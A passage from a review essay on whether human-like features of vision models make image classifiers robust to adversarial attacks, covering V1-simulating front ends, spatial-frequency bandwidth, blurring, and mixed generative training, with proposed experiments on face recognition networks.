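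Among the 17 classifiers, those that resisted attack better did not agree with people more. However, with so few classifiers, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relation. It also included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training made these classifiers more human-like. It does show that they still differ clearly from people on images of this kind.

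Adversarial training helps explain this. It does not directly constrain where a model draws the boundaries between categories for images far from any training photograph, and the generator's images may be among these.

### A simulated visual cortex

Another approach is to copy part of the visual system. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, by Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), first reports that networks with a layer more like V1 were also more robust to adversarial attacks. The researchers then built VOneNets, which replace the front of an ordinary network with a simulation of V1.

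*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the simulation's three steps. First, a bank of filters measures how strongly each small area of the image resembles stripes of a particular width and orientation. The developers draw these widths and orientations at random from the ranges that neuroscientists have observed in real cells, and training doesn't change them. Second, the filter outputs pass through formulas that imitate the two main types of V1 cell, with 256 channels for each. Third, the simulation adds random noise, because real cells' responses to the same image vary. An ordinary trainable network then processes the result.

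VOneNets resisted white-box attacks better than ordinary networks but were only marginally better with distorted images, according to the meta-review at NeurIPS, which published the paper. Dapello and colleagues report that all parts of the simulation contributed to robustness. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, reports that removing the filters for fine stripes lowered robustness to white-box attacks, although it helped with blurred pictures. If networks were vulnerable simply because they respond to fine detail that people miss, removing those filters should have made attacks harder.

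It is uncertain how much of the gain would survive a stronger attack. Hoak and colleagues excluded all seven VOneNets from their comparison because AutoAttack could not run on them, which they attribute to altered or masked gradients. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of these models. The suspicion is reasonable, but AutoAttack's failure to run doesn't show whether the models are robust. Random noise may be one obstacle, but an attacker can average it out, and a developer can switch it off, as *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision* did for small images.

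*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the simulation has to match real V1 cells to be useful. Its tests include 15 common kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. Like the distortions in other studies, these corruptions cannot replace an attack as a test.

Even if VOneNets proved robust under every attack, this would not support the idea that holistic perception protects people. Each filter in the simulation responds only to one small area of the image, so the benefit would come from imitating an early, local stage of human vision.

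### Coarse and fine detail

People may also ignore some of the detail that networks use. Spatial frequency measures how fine a detail is, in cycles of light and dark across the image. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks use to recognise objects. They added noise in one of seven frequency bands at a time to grey, low-contrast photographs. If noise in a band makes recognition much harder, the observer must rely on information in that band.

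For each band, they found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50 per cent, then fitted a bell curve to the results. If σ is the standard deviation of the curve in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency, then the width of the curve at half its height is

$$\text{bandwidth}=2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

People had a bandwidth of 1.00 octave, so the highest frequency in their range was twice the lowest. The networks' bandwidths ran from 2.30 octaves (a fivefold range) to 5.98 octaves (a 63-fold range). Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people used a similarly narrow band to recognise letters and faces.

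This suggests that adversarial examples may work by changing frequencies that the network uses but people don't, which would mislead only the network. Networks with a narrower band should then be harder to fool. But bandwidth did not reliably predict robustness across all 76 networks. Among the adversarially trained ones, more robust networks actually had wider bands, and so were less like people.

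Bandwidth and two other properties of the curve together explained 66 per cent of the variation in robustness among the adversarially trained networks. But there were only about ten of these networks, all versions of the same ResNet-50, and with ten networks, three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variation by chance. The attack was projected gradient descent with up to 32 steps, a less demanding test than AutoAttack.

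Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing the band might make networks more robust. Their experiment doesn't rule this out, since they compared existing networks instead of changing the band directly. However, adversarial training, the only intervention in their data, made networks more robust while widening the band.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, changed the frequencies that reach a network by blurring the pictures before testing it. They were trying to explain why Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures, made unusually human-like mistakes. Others had attributed this to its training as a generator. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail.

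They measured the similarity of mistakes by error consistency. If *p* is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and *e* is the share expected from their accuracies alone, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p-e}{1-e}$$

For example, two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time would coincide on 68 per cent of pictures even if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually coincide on 80 per cent, κ is 0.375. The table shows the results for a large model trained on images and text:

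| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Model, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring raised the model's shape bias to the human level without any retraining. The best filter that Wolff and colleagues found by search also removed mostly fine detail. They explain the result by noting that the eye's optics and the early stages of vision reduce fine detail in much the same way when people see a picture for only 200 milliseconds. Part of the apparent difference between people and machines could therefore come from limited eyesight rather than from seeing objects as wholes.

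Their main experiments did not include an adversarial attack, and blurring is unlikely to stop one that takes the blur into account. Their best blur spreads each pixel with a standard deviation of σ = 2.5 pixels. Stripes that repeat every *d* pixels keep this share of their contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/d^2}$$

After the blur, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 0.1 per cent of their contrast, but stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 89 per cent. An attacker who knows about the blur can therefore use coarser patterns. Blurring limits the choice of patterns and may force the attacker to make larger changes, but the network remains as sensitive as before to the coarse changes that get through.

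### Training networks to model whole images

An ordinary classifier only has to learn what separates one category from another, while a generative model has to learn what images look like in general. This might make the generative model rely on the whole object. Previous comparisons of the two were hard to interpret because the models also differed in size, design and training data.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained the same kind of network towards both goals in different proportions. The probability of an image *x* together with its label *y* splits into two parts:

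$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

The first part rewards correct labels, and the second rewards giving a high probability to real images. A setting α controls the balance between them, from 0 (labels only) to 1 (images only). The researchers rescaled the second part during training so that neither part dominated. They trained 11 versions with α in steps of 0.1 and compared them with people on six benchmarks, including glossiness judgments, shape bias, and which regions of a picture help people recognise an object.

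On all six benchmarks, the most human-like version had an intermediate setting, from about 0.3 for the helpful regions to 0.8 for people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. This is weaker evidence for a mixture than it may seem, because a version trained only on images never learns the categories and so is bound to do badly on several benchmarks. Also, nine of the 11 settings are intermediate, so by luck alone all six best settings would be intermediate about 30 per cent of the time. Still, most of the best settings lay between 0.5 and 0.6, and luck would not usually put them so close together.

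Chang Ortega and colleagues do not include an adversarial attack in their main results, and they caution that resemblance to people does not guarantee robustness. The best mixed versions reached a shape bias of about 0.7. If shape bias protects networks, these versions should be harder to fool than the one trained only on labels. Attacking all 11 versions would be a fairer test than comparing unrelated models, because they share a design and training data.

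### From objects to faces

All these studies used objects or other non-face material. None tested the central claim about faces, that a more holistic network is harder to fool. Their results also don't transfer easily to faces. Shape bias concerns conflicts between categories such as cat and elephant, whereas all faces share the same basic shape. Blurring matters less, since in Zhao and colleagues' experiment face networks recognised blurred celebrities about as well as people did.

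Researchers could fill the gap with a comparison like Hoak and colleagues', using face networks and measuring how much one part of a face affects a network's response to another. They would need about 60 networks to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.36, the strongest Hoak and colleagues found for average neural scores. They would also have to control for ordinary accuracy, because a more accurate network might be both more holistic and more robust.

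A smaller experiment could test cause and effect more directly. Researchers could train several versions of one face network on the same photographs, varying only how large a region of the face its units can combine, as Tan and Poggio varied template size in their simulation. They would then set a separate match threshold for each version, attack each with full knowledge of its design, and compare how large a change was needed to fool each one.

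The attacks should include both faint changes spread over the face and visible changes to everything except the few features a network relies on most. In theory, holistic processing has a clear advantage only against the second kind, so a single robustness score could hide a real benefit.
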